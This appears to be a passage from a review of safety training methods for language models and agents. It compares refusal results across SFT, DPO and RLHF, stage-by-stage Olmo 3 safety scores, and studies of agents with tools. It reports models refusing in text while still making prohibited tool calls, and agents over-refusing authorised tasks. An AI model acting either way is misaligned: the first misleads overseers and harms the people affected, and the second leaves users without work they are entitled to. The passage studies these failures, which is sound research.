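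The second row used the same reward model as PPO, but only to choose among replies that the SFT model had written. PPO did far better because it changed what the model writes. The first row isn't a fair test of SFT, since that model was trained without safety data. The paper offers the SFT term in ORPO's loss only as a possible explanation for ORPO's poor generalisation. ORPO did well in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, but it was compared there only with two forms of SFT, so that result is consistent with these.

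DPO's lead didn't hold on a second model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, without PPO, DPO's rate on both unfamiliar collections was about 42%, compared with 16% to 17% for KTO. This weakens the case for any general ranking of the offline methods. PPO's result still stands, but only for one old model. All the methods rarely refused ordinary instructions, but the study didn't test harmless prompts that look harmful, where over-refusal is most likely.

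### Olmo 3 after each stage

Few developers publish safety scores for each stage of training, but Ai2 did so in *Olmo 3*. Higher scores are better. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think models reason first:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
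| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Both Instruct models ended slightly below their SFT safety scores, while both Think models improved at every stage. The larger Think model's score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when Ai2 extended RL from 750 to 2,300 steps, even though the RL prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. RL could have generalised to safety, but Ai2 doesn't explain the increase.

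An outside test is less favourable to the later stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter models on two benchmarks:

| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

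DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, whereas Ai2's safety scores for the same models rose slightly. Both results could be right if Ai2's score also rewards answering harmless requests, because DPO on Olmo's preference pairs reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and some of those pairs taught compliance. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave twice as many unsafe answers as its SFT version. A developer using this recipe should therefore keep the SFT model and compare every later version with it.

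The Think models were less safe than the Instruct models at each stage, as Ren and colleagues' results would suggest. But the two branches used different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### From chat to tools

All these tests score text. An agent can also do harm by sending money or deleting records, and most safety training gives it no practice in declining to act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each had a chat version and a version in which the model could use tools, such as one for wire transfers. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as filling in an approval field with "skip_approval". The last column covers only requests that the model had refused in chat:

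| Model | Refused in chat | Refused in chat, but unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. Command R's low figure is partly misleading because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model can even refuse in its text while making a prohibited tool call.

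Part of the cause lies in the models' activations. Gupta and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in each model, and in four of the five models the signal along it was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders helped more in some models. Compared with a neutral prompt, it reduced Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

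Some of the gap between the chat and tool results may come from wording, since only the tool prompts named the tools to use. The study also didn't vary the training method, so it can't show which of SFT, DPO and online RLHF produces safety that carries over best.

Agents can over-refuse too. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separately varies whether a task looks risky and whether the user has permission for it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. A test containing only unauthorised actions would have missed the low completion rate.

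Developers can apply the same training methods to whole sequences of actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which combines demonstrations of refusing harmful tasks with demonstrations of completing harmless ones in several steps. In the online training method from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the model plans, checks the plan for safety, and then acts or refuses. An AI judge supplies the reward by comparing pairs of complete attempts, so nobody has to write or label a reference sequence.

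*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes too far in arguing that no such training can make agents safe. Its reason is that the harm depends on what the user has authorised, which the text the model sees doesn't contain. But GPT-5.5 blocked nearly all unauthorised actions when evidence about permission appeared during the task. The paper's practical advice, to give an agent only the access it needs and enforce the limits outside the model, is still sound whichever training method a developer chooses. If the pharmacy's software rejects any order above a set number of tablets, the agent can't place one for 300, even if its training fails.
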